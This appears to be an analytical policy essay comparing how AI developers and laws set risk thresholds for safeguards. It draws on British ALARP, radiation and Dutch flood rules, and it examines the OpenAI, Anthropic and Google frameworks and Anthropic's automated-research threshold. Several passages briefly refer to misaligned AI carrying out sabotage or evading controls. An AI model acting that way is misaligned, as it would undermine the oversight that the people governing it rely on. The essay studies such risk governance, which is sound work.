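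The earlier five-year example gives an idea of the size of the effect for AI. Harm doubled every six months in each domain, and the $2 billion autonomy package removed half the autonomy harm, with a trigger of 400 deaths a year. Suppose the package also delays progress in the other domains by two months. That would reduce the harm there by about a fifth. By then the CBRN and cyber packages are already running and leave 20% and 50% of the original harm, so the autonomy package averts

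0.5H + 0.2 × (0.2H + 0.5H) = 0.64H.

At $10 million per death, the trigger falls from 400 deaths a year to about 313, and the package starts two months earlier. The effect would be larger if the other safeguards were weaker, because faster progress would then do more damage. If those safeguards removed nearly all the harm in their domains, the autonomy package would have little left to avert there.

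Slowing automated research could also increase harm in the other domains, because that research might produce better software patches, vaccines and safety methods. If the delay raised the remaining harm in those domains by a fifth instead of reducing it, the trigger would rise to about 556 deaths a year and be reached nearly three months later than in the original example. Which effect is larger probably varies between domains, because a company can install a software patch within days, while a vaccine has to go through trials and manufacturing before it protects anyone.

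The equal-harm rule needs a convention for counting these indirect deaths. Suppose faster research adds 50 expected deaths a year from biological attacks. If the developer counts them in both domains, both thresholds are reached earlier because of the same 50 deaths. If it counts them only in biology, it may start a biological filter but add no new safeguard to the research that caused the increase. If it counts them only in autonomy, where the cause lies, the biology threshold no longer reflects all the biological harm the public faces.

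## Combining a common risk ceiling with a common cost rule

Regulators in several established fields combine the two rules. They set a ceiling on risk that applies regardless of what protection costs, and below that ceiling they consider whether each further safeguard is worth its cost.

### The British limit and the duty beneath it

Since 1974, British employers have had a legal duty to protect workers and the public "so far as is reasonably practicable". Regulators usually call this keeping risk "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. Under a test from a 1949 court case against the National Coal Board, an employer may leave out a safety measure only if the money, time or trouble it required would be grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. The Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP* tells inspectors to ask what more an operator could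 do, and why it shouldn't do it.

ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), a draft for consultation, also sets a limit, treating a yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 for a worker, or 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public, as unacceptable. Below 1 in a million, the risk is "broadly acceptable" for either group, and inspectors stop pressing for improvements, although the operator's legal duty continues. These figures come from *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), in which the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, extended the nuclear framework to other industries.

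No law or court has defined how large a disproportion must be to count as gross. The usual figures come from the 1987 inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, where John Locke, a former head of HSE, suggested that costs could be up to three times the benefits for risks to workers, about twice for low risks to the public and about ten times for higher public risks. HSE describes these as rules of thumb and has no formula for deciding when a disproportion is gross.

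In 2008, HSE valued preventing a statistical death at about £1.65 million. With Locke's factors, an operator would have had to spend up to £3.3 million to prevent a death where the public risk was low, and up to £16.5 million where it was high. ALARP multiplies the price of risk by a disproportion factor, g, so the operator must adopt a package unless its cost, k, exceeds gλeH.

HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, since withdrawn, covered chemical plants and other major hazards. It assumed that g rises with risk, from 1 to perhaps 10. Above the limit for individuals, operators had to reduce the risk almost regardless of cost, so the ceiling is the level of risk above which g is effectively infinite.

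### Radiation: a dose limit and a price

Radiation protection has the same two layers. *Revisiting Tolerability and Reasonableness in the System of Radiological Protection* links tolerable risk to dose limits and reasonable protection to "optimization". Optimization means that operators keep doses as low as they reasonably can, given economic and social factors.

British law caps a worker's radiation dose at 20 millisieverts (mSv) a year and a member of the public's at 1 mSv. The standard model assumes that each sievert, or 1,000 mSv, adds 5 percentage points to a person's chance of eventually dying of cancer (Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce, *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025*). A year at the worker limit therefore adds 0.02 × 0.05, or 1 in 1,000, to that chance, which matches the general limit on risk to workers.

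Below the dose limits, a regulator can put a price on collective dose, the total received by everyone exposed. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set its price in 2022 at $5,200 per person-rem, in 2014 dollars. One person-rem is 10 mSv to one person, or 1 mSv to each of ten people. Suppose better ventilation would cut the yearly dose of 2,000 people by 1 mSv each. That would avoid 200 person-rem a year, valued at $1.04 million, so the ventilation is worth buying at $900,000 a year but not at $1.2 million. At a 5% risk of death per sievert, this price comes to $10.4 million per statistical death.

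The conversion assumes that harm is proportional to dose, however small the dose. Some critics believe radiation does no harm below some threshold, and the Taskforce notes that a US executive order signals a move away from both the proportional model and the principle of keeping doses as low as reasonably achievable. If the critics are right, money spent on reducing tiny doses to thousands of people averts no deaths, and a uniform price per unit of dose would result in very different prices per death averted.

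### Dutch flood standards since 2017

The Netherlands adopted a combined rule for floods in January 2017. By 2050, everyone living behind the main flood defences should face a yearly chance of at most 1 in 100,000 of dying in a flood. The government sets stricter standards for dikes where a flood could kill many people at once, or where the economic damage justifies the cost. The resulting standard for nearly every stretch of dike is a yearly flood probability between 1 in 300 and 1 in 100,000.

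Suppose a flood would kill 1% of the people in a neighbourhood. To keep each person's yearly risk of death at 1 in 100,000, the dike can fail no more than once in 1,000 years on average. If costs and benefits alone would justify only a 1 in 300 standard, the dike must still meet the 1 in 1,000 standard. If they would justify 1 in 3,000, the dike must meet that stricter standard.

Eijgenraam, Kind and colleagues estimate that tightening standards only where the benefits justified it would cost €7.8 billion less than tightening them tenfold everywhere. But that estimate is based on economic efficiency, and guaranteeing everyone a minimum level of protection can only add to the cost. The extra money goes to places where a long dike protects few people, because the cost rule alone would protect them poorly.

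### The combined rule for AI thresholds

For AI, the equivalent is to start each safeguard package at whichever trigger comes first:

trigger = the lower of h and k/(λe).

Expensive packages start when expected harm reaches the common ceiling, h, while the price of risk determines when cheap ones start. In the earlier three-domain example, a ceiling of 100 deaths a year leaves the CBRN trigger unchanged and lowers the other two.

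| Ceiling, deaths a year | Triggers for CBRN, cyber and autonomy | Cost over five years | Deaths averted | Cost per extra death averted, compared with no ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.25, 120, 400 | $2,468m | 1,138 | |
| 200 | 6.25, 120, 200 | $3,468m | 1,211 | $13.9m |
| 100 | 6.25, 100, 100 | $4,547m | 1,254 | $18.0m |
| 50 | 6.25, 50, 50 | $5,847m | 1,290 | $22.3m |

With a ceiling of 100, society spends about $2,079 million more and averts about 115 more deaths. Nearly all the extra money, $2,000 million, pays for starting the autonomy package a year earlier. Deaths from autonomy over the five years fall from 513 to 405.

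Each of the 115 extra deaths averted costs about $18 million, although society was otherwise prepared to pay only $10 million. To guarantee the ceiling, society therefore pays about $925 million more than it would consider those lives to be worth under the cost rule alone. The cost per death averted also rises quickly as the ceiling is lowered. Lowering it from 100 to 50 averts another 36 deaths, at $36 million each.

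The cost rule is still useful when risk is below the ceiling. If the developer used only an equal-harm limit of 100, it would start the CBRN package two years later. That would save $100 million but allow 54 more deaths, so the developer would be turning down protection that costs about $1.8 million per death prevented.

A ceiling also limits how much a developer can gain by exaggerating its costs. Doubling the claimed cost of the autonomy package would raise the cost rule's trigger to 800 deaths a year, but the package would still have to start at 100. The ceiling doesn't protect against a low estimate of H, because both parts of the rule use H. If the developer underestimated H tenfold, it would start the autonomy package when the true figure was 1,000 deaths a year.

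### Who would set the ceiling

Koessler and colleagues would prefer a regulator to set AI risk limits. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce, which the British government commissioned, thinks elected governments should define what is tolerable and leave regulators to apply it, because the definition depends on how society values an activity's benefits as well as its risks. The taskforce argues that the government left this unclear in the nuclear industry, so regulators had to define it themselves.

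It also recommends that the government count the wider benefits of nuclear power, such as burning less gas, when defining tolerable risk. Similarly, a government that expected AI to speed up medical research could allow for that once, when setting the risk ceiling, instead of hearing the same argument from each developer that wanted an exception.

The British numbers themselves would transfer badly to AI. They limit the risk to each individual, which makes sense when a reactor mainly endangers its workers and neighbours. But a model that many people can misuse may endanger almost everyone. If all eight billion people faced the British limit of 1 in 10,000, we would expect 800,000 deaths a year.

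The ONR draft also limits the chance of an accident that kills 100 or more people to 1 in 100,000 a year for each site. At Righetti's biological threshold, AI adds about 12,000 expected deaths a year worldwide. Spread evenly across the world's population, that is a yearly risk of 1.5 in a million per person, only slightly above "broadly acceptable". But the yearly chance of an epidemic rises by 0.9 percentage points, which is 900 times the limit for a large accident at one nuclear site. A limit on individual risk would therefore permit far too much, so an AI ceiling should limit total expected deaths or the chance of a disaster instead.

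Some people may need extra protection beneath a common ceiling. Koessler and colleagues point out that US oil and gas facilities must meet stricter limits for places such as schools, hospitals and prisons. HSE's withdrawn guidance offered another method, raising the disproportion factor near hospitals or large numbers of children. Either method could work for hospital patients exposed to cyberattacks.

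### When no safeguard is good enough

The combined rule sets when a package starts, but it doesn't guarantee that the package keeps harm below the ceiling. In the example, the cyber and autonomy packages each halve expected harm, from 100 deaths a year to 50, but harm doubles every six months, so it is back at 100 half a year later. By the end of the five years, a package would have to remove about 90% of the harm to keep it below the ceiling.

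ONR generally expects new nuclear facilities to meet its limits from the start. An existing facility may keep operating above a limit only if its operator can show that no reasonably practicable improvement is available in the short term and has a plan to reduce the risk as soon as it can. Otherwise inspectors consider shutting the facility down. When ONR judges the risk at an ageing facility to be intolerable, it expects the operator to stop running it unless there is no safer alternative.

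That exception makes sense for an old store of radioactive waste, which stays dangerous even after the site shuts down. A model that runs only on its developer's servers is more like a new reactor, because the developer can keep it switched off. Once a developer has released a model's weights, though, it can't recall them, so the ceiling has to apply before release.

For autonomy, the last resort might be the $20 billion pause discussed earlier. Again assuming that it removed 95% of the harm, it would hold the remaining harm below 100 deaths a year for the final 14 months. It would cost about $21 billion more than continuing the existing package and avert about 268 more deaths, or $79 million per additional death averted. A ceiling on the harm that remains after safeguards can therefore be far more expensive than a ceiling on triggers, and a government should decide beforehand whether it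 would enforce a ceiling on remaining harm.

Developers would probably argue that a pause achieves nothing if a rival offers an equally dangerous model. ONR wouldn't accept this argument in a nuclear operator's ALARP case, because the operator can count only risks and costs within its own undertaking. But ONR can consider effects on other sites when it decides what to enforce. The same arrangement would suit AI. An individual developer couldn't use its rivals' models to justify not pausing, but a regulator could coordinate a pause or take account of models it can't regulate.

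A developer might also ask to exceed the ceiling for a short time. Suppose a model would cause deaths at a rate of 600 a year but will be available for only one month. That is 50 expected deaths over the year, below a ceiling of 100. ONR's draft principles warn inspectors not to accept this kind of averaging as the only justification for a period of higher risk, and to watch for operators that keep extending the period.

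### Does gross disproportion make the domains unequal again?

The result depends on whether the factor varies. A fixed factor of three raises the price per death from $10 million to $30 million. The triggers fall to 2.1, 40 and 133 deaths a year, and the highest is still 64 times the lowest.

A fixed factor also compares well with the ceiling. Over five years it costs $4,568 million, about $21 million more than the combined rule with a ceiling of 100, and averts about 1,266 deaths, 12 more than that rule. A government that cares only about the total should therefore raise the price of risk and not set a ceiling. The argument for a ceiling must be that different people bear the autonomy risk, or that nobody trusts the developer's figures for k and e.

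A factor that rises with risk has a different effect. Suppose g is 1 when expected harm is one death a year and rises to 10 at the ceiling of 100, following the square root of H. The results are:

| | CBRN | Cyber | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger, deaths a year | 3.4 | 24 | 54 |
| Disproportion factor at trigger | 1.8 | 4.9 | 7.4 |
| Cost per death averted at trigger | $18m | $49m | $74m |

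The highest trigger is now only 16 times the lowest, but averting a death costs four times as much in autonomy as in CBRN. This compromise equalizes neither harm nor marginal cost, but it applies the same schedule to every domain, and anyone can work out how much more society is paying to reduce the larger risk.

British practice is less predictable because inspectors judge disproportion case by case. If a regulator applied a factor of ten to CBRN and two to autonomy, the triggers would be about 0.6 and 200 deaths a year, a 320-fold difference. An AI regulator could avoid this by publishing one schedule for all domains. It would also have to decide what counts as a cost. ONR lets operators count their own costs, including lost profit, but not costs that fall outside their undertaking. The same approach to AI would leave out most of what a biologist loses when a filter blocks a legitimate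 question, so by the cost rule's standards k would be too low and the package would start too early.

### Too vague, or too cautious?

Operators complain that they can't tell when they have done enough. Hazards Forum's *Risk, regulation and innovation* reports that inspectors reach different conclusions about the same installation, and that regulators sometimes tell operators that only a court can settle the point. The courts haven't settled it either. The UK's highest court examined the gross disproportion test in 2011 (Nail, 2025, *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk*), and one of the judges, Lord Mance, called the phrase "an unjustified gloss" on the law. The Taskforce found that lawyers disagree about whether his remark is binding.

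The Taskforce proposed replacing gross disproportion with a test of whether a measure is proportionate. The test would take into account the hazard, its likelihood, the number of people it could hurt, the cost, official guidance and whether the measure would prevent a desirable activity. I don't think this would be much clearer, since it leaves open how to weigh those factors. In *Building our nuclear nation* (2026), the UK government instead promised to define "grossly disproportionate" in law, and planned to finish by the end of the year.

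The usual defence of a flexible duty is that a fixed formula can't anticipate every hazard. Most of the detail comes from "relevant good practice", the controls that normally satisfy the duty in similar circumstances. An operator that adopts them seldom needs a detailed calculation. ONR concedes that good practice helps less with novel risks. AI developers have little established practice to copy, so a vague duty would be a bigger problem for them, and a published price of risk would be more useful.

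The other complaint is that standards under ALARP keep getting stricter. Under ONR's target, inspectors have stopped asking for further reductions once a nuclear site in normal operation gives a member of the public less than 0.02 mSv a year. The average person in Britain receives about 2.7 mSv a year from all sources, mostly natural radiation and medical procedures. The Taskforce says that ONR lowered its dose targets in 2006 because typical doses in the industry had fallen, even though estimates of the risk had hardly changed. In one reactor design, the developer added expensive filters that reduced the dose from emissions by a ten-thousandth of the legal limit.

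Some of this may be the fault of operators who don't argue back. The Atomic Weapons Establishment, which makes Britain's nuclear warheads, saved about £94 million and nine months on one programme by pressing for proportionate earthquake protection under the existing rules. In its draft, ONR now calls the lower level a "regulatory focus level" and tells inspectors not to treat it as a target. ONR's *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles* (2026) presents the revision as a way to make decisions more consistent and proportionate. The government has kept the legal dose limits and the tolerability framework.

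Others doubt that caution is the real problem. In its response to the Taskforce, ONR (2025) defended independent assessment as essential to confidence in nuclear safety. Andy Stirling and Phil Johnstone argue in Policy Brief's *UK Civil-Military Nuclear Policy* (2026) that, in its drive to deregulate, the government relies on assumption, downplays safety risks and never compares nuclear power with cheaper, faster alternatives.

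The cost rule can distinguish a useful ratchet from a wasteful one. When Anthropic made its CBRN filters far cheaper to run, k fell, and that alone justified a lower trigger. A regulator that lowered every developer's trigger merely because one cautious company had started its safeguards early would repeat the mistake that the Taskforce says was made with the dose targets.

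## What AI safety frameworks and laws make equal

A developer that applied the equal-harm rule would have to state a unit of harm, a probability and a limit. To apply the cost rule, it would also have to state a price. Current AI frameworks and laws contain some of these, but none contains all four.

OpenAI classified Astra under its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, which it has promised to rewrite. In May 2026 it added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its legal duties in California and the European Union. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed that version as current on 2 December. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) reached version 3.1 in April.

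Three legal texts also matter: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, and the EU's Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show they comply with the EU's AI Act.

| | Minimum size of harm | Probability | Acceptable risk | Role of cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | None | Safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk | Choose the least disruptive adequate measure |
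| OpenAI, governance framework | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion, in one incident | Considered, but no figure | "Acceptable levels", no figure | None stated |
| Anthropic | "Catastrophic", no figure | None | A strong argument, different for each threshold | Benefits should justify risks |
| Google | "Severe", no figure | None | Judged by domain | Safeguards should be proportionate |
| SB 53 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion, in one incident | "Foreseeable and material" | Left to the developer | None stated |
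| RAISE Act, as first passed | 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion | None | No "unreasonable risk" | None stated |
| EU Code of Practice | No figure | Developer estimates it | Developer's own risk tiers | No price |

### Severity floors

The first column of the table gives each document's severity floor, the smallest harm that counts as severe or catastrophic. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets the same floor for biology, cyber and self-improvement. That floor is either "thousands" of deaths or grave injuries or "hundreds of billions" of dollars in damage, and the two figures together imply an exchange rate. If "thousands" starts at 2,000 and "hundreds of billions" at $200 billion, the framework treats one death or grave injury as equivalent to $100 million of damage.

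The US Department of Transportation values a statistical death at $14.2 million, which would make $200 billion equivalent to about 14,000 deaths. By that measure, a cyberattack that causes only financial damage has to do seven times as much harm as an epidemic before OpenAI counts it as severe. Under the governance framework, which implies $20 million per death, the factor is 1.4.

The governance framework's floor is at least 40 times lower for deaths and 200 times lower for money than the Preparedness Framework's, yet the capability thresholds hardly differ. The governance framework's second and third tiers for biological and chemical weapons repeat the Preparedness Framework's definitions of High and Critical almost word for word, and the cyber tiers are close. If OpenAI had calculated its thresholds from the floor, such a large change should have moved them. The floor seems to influence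 which risks OpenAI tracks more than where it sets the thresholds. Severity is one of the Preparedness Framework's five criteria for tracking a risk, along with whether the risk is plausible, measurable, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy.

OpenAI took the lower floor of 50 from California's law, which counts serious injuries as well as deaths. New York's legislature passed a floor of 100 deaths or serious injuries in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after agreeing to amendments that follow California's text, so 50 is the safer figure for developers to use. The EU's AI Act gives no number and refers instead to large-scale effects on public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

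Anthropic uses "catastrophic" in its ordinary sense, gives existential threats and the destabilization of global systems as examples, and covers legal definitions in separate documents. Its threshold for novel weapons is more specific and refers to events at least as bad as COVID-19. Google doesn't define "severe" either, though in April it added a lower tier of CBRN capability for harm that is "significant but not severe".

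### Why a shared floor does not equalize expected harm

Suppose three domains have the same floor of 50 deaths in a single incident. The other numbers are invented.

| | CBRN | Cyber | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of an incident above the floor | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 20 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Average deaths in such an incident | 100,000 | 60 | 1,000,000 |
| Expected deaths a year from these incidents | 100 | 3 | 10 |
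| Expected deaths a year from smaller incidents | 0 | 400 | 0 |
| Total expected deaths a year | 100 | 403 | 10 |

All three domains include disasters above the floor, but expected deaths from those disasters are 33 times as high in CBRN as in cyber. Adding the smaller incidents makes cyber the most harmful domain.

A $1 billion floor for single incidents can exclude ransomware, even when the attacks add up to more than that. On Murray and colleagues' assumptions, ransomware groups could cost small and medium-sized businesses about $3 billion a year, but a typical successful attack costs about $0.8 million. None of those attacks would come near the floor unless a court treated thousands of them as one incident because the attackers used the same AI model.

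To turn a floor into an equal-harm rule, a regulator would have to set a maximum probability for each size of disaster. If each domain had one possible disaster that killed N people, its yearly probability could be at most

p = h / N.

With a limit, h, of ten expected deaths a year, a disaster that killed 50 people could have a yearly probability of up to 1 in 5. The maximum would be 1 in 10,000 for one that killed 100,000 people, and 1 in 800 million for one that killed all eight billion. No current framework or law contains such a schedule of maximum probabilities. OpenAI says in its governance framework that it estimates the severity and probability of CBRN, cyber and loss-of-control risks, and considers both when deciding whether to accept the remaining risk. It doesn't publish the estimates or say what combination of severity and probability it would refuse.

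### Different tests in different domains

Google's wording is the closest to an equal-harm rule. Its thresholds for CBRN, cyber and harmful manipulation all refer to "additional expected harm at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI, so they share a baseline and a kind of harm. But Google doesn't specify how much additional harm is needed, so a threshold might be reached at one extra expected death a year or at 1,000.

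Expected harm isn't part of either autonomy threshold. A model reaches the first when its use has substantially accelerated AI progress beyond historical rates. It reaches the second when it can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at roughly comparable cost.

Google also uses different criteria for misuse than for AI research when it decides what remaining risk to accept. For misuse, it considers what other public models can do, reasoning that releasing its own would add little risk if a similarly capable model has few safeguards. For a model that speeds up AI research, the factors it lists for judging safeguards on release include how the model tends to behave, but not rivals' models. Suppose a model would enable 50 deaths a year, 45 of which would happen anyway with a rival's model. Google could count only five if the deaths came from cyber misuse,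 but its listed factors give no reason to subtract the 45 if they came from faster AI research. It does compare its security with rivals' in both cases.

Two of Anthropic's four thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and one concerns automated research. For weapons, Anthropic wants developers to make a strong argument that users won't become "significantly more likely" to cause a catastrophe. For misalignment, it wants them to argue that AI systems won't carry out sabotage that irreversibly and substantially raises the odds of a later global catastrophe. A 10% increase is meaningful for weapons attacks because people already attempt them without AI. Sabotage by misaligned AI has no such baseline, so a developer can't apply the same percentage to it.

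The safeguards differ as well:

- **Known weapons:** Anthropic will maintain or improve its current protections, which include filters, access controls, security and rewards for people who report jailbreaks.
- **Novel weapons:** It will extend those protections to more uses and recommend policies for detecting the threats early.
- **Misaligned AI:** It will report on its systems' capabilities and behaviour, its monitoring, and the overall risk.
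- **Automated research:** It will log and analyse all critical AI development, test its models' alignment systematically, and pursue ambitious security research.

These are Anthropic's own plans. Anthropic also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but says it can't commit to following them on its own. For automated research, the recommendations include security against the most capable states and controls that even a company's chief executive couldn't get around.

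Anthropic's table has no separate row for cyber, or for nuclear and radiological weapons. An Anthropic model could therefore gain the hacking ability that OpenAI calls Critical without reaching any threshold written for hacking. Anthropic still has cyber filters, but the table has no cyber threshold to compare with the biological ones for strictness.

OpenAI calls its thresholds High and Critical across domains, but thresholds with the same name don't always require the same safeguards. High in cyber requires the same kinds of protection as High in biology, plus protection against misaligned behaviour when OpenAI uses the model internally on a large scale. High in self-improvement requires only security protections. The definitions are more consistent. Across domains, High means that a model significantly increases an existing danger, and Critical means that it creates a new kind of danger.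 Each threshold therefore marks the same kind of change in each domain, but a large increase in an existing danger can cause more expected harm than a small chance of a new one.

The laws mostly leave these choices to developers. Under the EU Code, a developer defines measurable risk tiers for each risk, explains which tiers it would accept, and allows a margin of safety. Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a framework and can be fined up to $1 million each time it violates that framework, as *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* explains. The fine may encourage vaguer promises, because a numerical limit gives the state something definite to enforce. The RAISE bill that New York's legislature first passed went further and barred the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but it did not define unreasonable risk numerically.

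### How far developers put numbers on thresholds

The same assessment, which the non-profit SaferAI published in December 2025, scored 12 developers' frameworks on 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34%, and the median was 18%. The weakest area was risk analysis and evaluation, which covers how much risk a developer tolerates and how it turns that tolerance into thresholds. A developer that copied the best practice on every criterion in that area would have scored only 39%.

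None of the 12 developers stated its risk tolerance as severity multiplied by probability. Eight scored 10% or less on numerical capability thresholds, and all 12 scored 10% or less on measurable targets for misuse protections, such as a jailbreak success rate below 1%.

xAI and OpenAI were partial exceptions. xAI had a floor of more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage for some kinds of misuse, but no tolerance for loss of control. OpenAI put a number on its Critical threshold for self-improvement, which a model can reach by making a generation's worth of progress possible in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. The number makes the threshold easier to check, but it measures speed, so it doesn't help in comparing the threshold with one in biology.

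The scores cover what developers wrote down, which may differ from what they do. The scores also predate the current Anthropic and Google frameworks. Google, for example, has since added an explicit test for accepting misalignment risk. OpenAI's governance framework now mentions probability. But the new documents still don't state a numerical limit on expected harm, so the assessment's main criticism holds.

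### Where cost comes in

Google gives cost the clearest role. It wants safeguards to be proportionate to a model's expected impact, "thus balancing safety with innovation", and applies this principle when recommending how well developers should protect model weights. Its recommendations use a scale from RAND, a research organisation, on which higher levels require protection against more capable thieves.

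For CBRN and cyber, Google recommends slightly more than level 2. It says that higher levels in cyber are probably not worth the harm to innovation, because automated defences and social adaptation would limit the damage from a stolen model. For CBRN, its reason is that the people a model would help most are unlikely to be capable of a sophisticated theft. For fully automated research, it recommends level 4, even though this may substantially harm innovation.

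This resembles the cost rule, since Google accepts a higher cost where it expects a larger benefit. But Google uses cost to decide how strong security should be, and doesn't say that cost affects when the threshold is triggered. It also gives no dollar figure, so an outsider can't tell whether the last dollar spent on security buys the same protection in each domain.

Anthropic's policy has a broader test, which requires the company to explain in its risk reports whether it believes a model's benefits justify its risks, and why. This test compares totals, while the cost rule compares the cost and benefit of each additional safeguard. Suppose a model produces $50 billion of benefits a year and causes 1,000 statistical deaths, valued at $14.2 billion. The model passes because its benefits are larger. But if a safeguard costing $100 million a year could avert 500 of those deaths, at $200,000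 per death, the cost rule would require it, while a comparison of totals would let the developer leave it out.

Another clause in Anthropic's policy would sometimes address that omission. If a competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, though it won't necessarily delay a model. The clause is rather like "relevant good practice" in British safety law. It helps only after a competitor has adopted the safeguard, and it compares Anthropic's cost with the competitor's instead of with the harm averted.

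OpenAI's safety advisers try to recommend the most targeted and least disruptive measures that still reduce the risk enough. This fits the equal-harm rule better, because the developer first decides how much protection it needs and then looks for the least disruptive way to provide it.

All three companies take rivals into account in these judgements, but their procedures differ. If Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risk from other companies' models, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must approve the risk report. If OpenAI lowers its safeguards because of a rival, it must say so publicly and keep them more protective than the rival's. Neither procedure limits the total harm the companies can cause together.

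### Anthropic's automated-research threshold fires

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic told US regulators that it had met its threshold for automated research. Under its policy, either of two developments meets the threshold. The first is models that can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, which Anthropic says is not close. The second is a doubling in the speed of AI progress, plausibly due in large part to automation, with further acceleration likely if the trend continues.

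"Double" means making two years' worth of progress in one. If models normally improved ninefold in a year, by a measure that combines computing power and better methods, doubling the pace would mean improving 81-fold in a year. Anthropic compares the pace with both the progress it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest progress it has sustained without that help over at least three model generations.

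The policy lets Anthropic "observe or expect" the doubling, and the company relied on what it expected. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces the change in the company's position through three versions of the filing for its stock-market listing. On 2 November, Anthropic said it might "imminently" meet the threshold. On 9 November, it said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. On 10 November, it said it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. This is compatible with the 9 November statement, which was about a single model.

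Outside evidence suggests the call was close. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main figures from METR, the evaluator that had reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and spent more than eleven weeks at the company. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate from benchmark scores was 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and adding other developers' models lowered it to 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration.

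METR also reviewed Anthropic's August risk report, which put the acceleration below a factor of two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low but thought they might already have crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, the private version of Anthropic's report implied a factor of 1.97, and most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards "not crossed". Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra as leaning towards "crossed" on the later evidence.

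The difference between 1.97 and 2 would matter little under either rule. In the five-year example, harm doubles every six months, so it grows fourfold in a year. If harm kept pace with capability, doubling the speed of capability progress would make harm grow 16-fold in a year, while a factor of 1.97 would make it grow 15.3-fold. METR's wider range matters far more, because a factor of 1.3 would mean sixfold growth and a factor of 3 would mean 64-fold growth.

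The larger difficulty is that Anthropic's threshold measures how fast capabilities grow, while both rules depend on the level of expected harm, H. Progress could double in speed whether H is one death a year or 1,000. Applying the equal-harm rule to the trigger would have required Anthropic to estimate the harm from faster research and compare it with a limit.

The cost rule would also need the cost and effectiveness of each safeguard. Suppose logging all AI development costs $100 million a year and removes 10% of autonomy risk. At $10 million per death averted, Anthropic should start once expected harm reaches

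100 / (10 × 0.1) = 100 deaths a year.

A 1 in 80 million chance of human extinction per year would reach that level. If these invented figures were even roughly right, logging would probably have started under the cost rule long before research doubled in speed. Security research is harder to judge this way because much of its benefit comes later.

OpenAI sets a different rate of progress as its threshold for the same danger. Its Critical threshold requires a fivefold acceleration over 2024, sustained for several months, or an AI research scientist better than any human. A company whose rate of progress had only doubled could therefore meet Anthropic's threshold while remaining below OpenAI's. At Critical, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards, whereas reaching Anthropic's threshold doesn't by itself require a pause. Anthropic has promised to delay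 in two situations: when it has a clear lead and can't show that catastrophic risk is contained, or when all its leading competitors have strong protections that it hasn't matched.

Relying on a forecast is reasonable, because expected harm is always a forecast and a developer that waits for benchmark results learns about faster research only after it has happened. But outsiders need to be able to check the forecast. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. Zinner notes that the missing material includes forecasts for future models, and that the filing doesn't specify how much acceleration Anthropic expects or when.

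Anthropic's policy requires outside review of a heavily redacted risk report if the report covers a model that has crossed this threshold. It is unclear whether the requirement applies when the company expects a future model to bring the acceleration but says its current model has not crossed the threshold.

Under either rule, faster progress would also be a reason to lower the thresholds in other domains. In the five-year example, a developer that needs six months to prepare a package already has to halve its threshold. If progress and the growth in harm both double in speed, harm quadruples in those six months, so the threshold has to fall to a quarter of the calculated level. The cost rule's thresholds would drop from about 3, 60 and 200 deaths a year to about 1.6, 30 and 100. Anthropic's policy says that faster AI research could very quickly bring about all the other threats it covers,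 but it doesn't lower the weapons or misalignment thresholds when the research threshold is reached.
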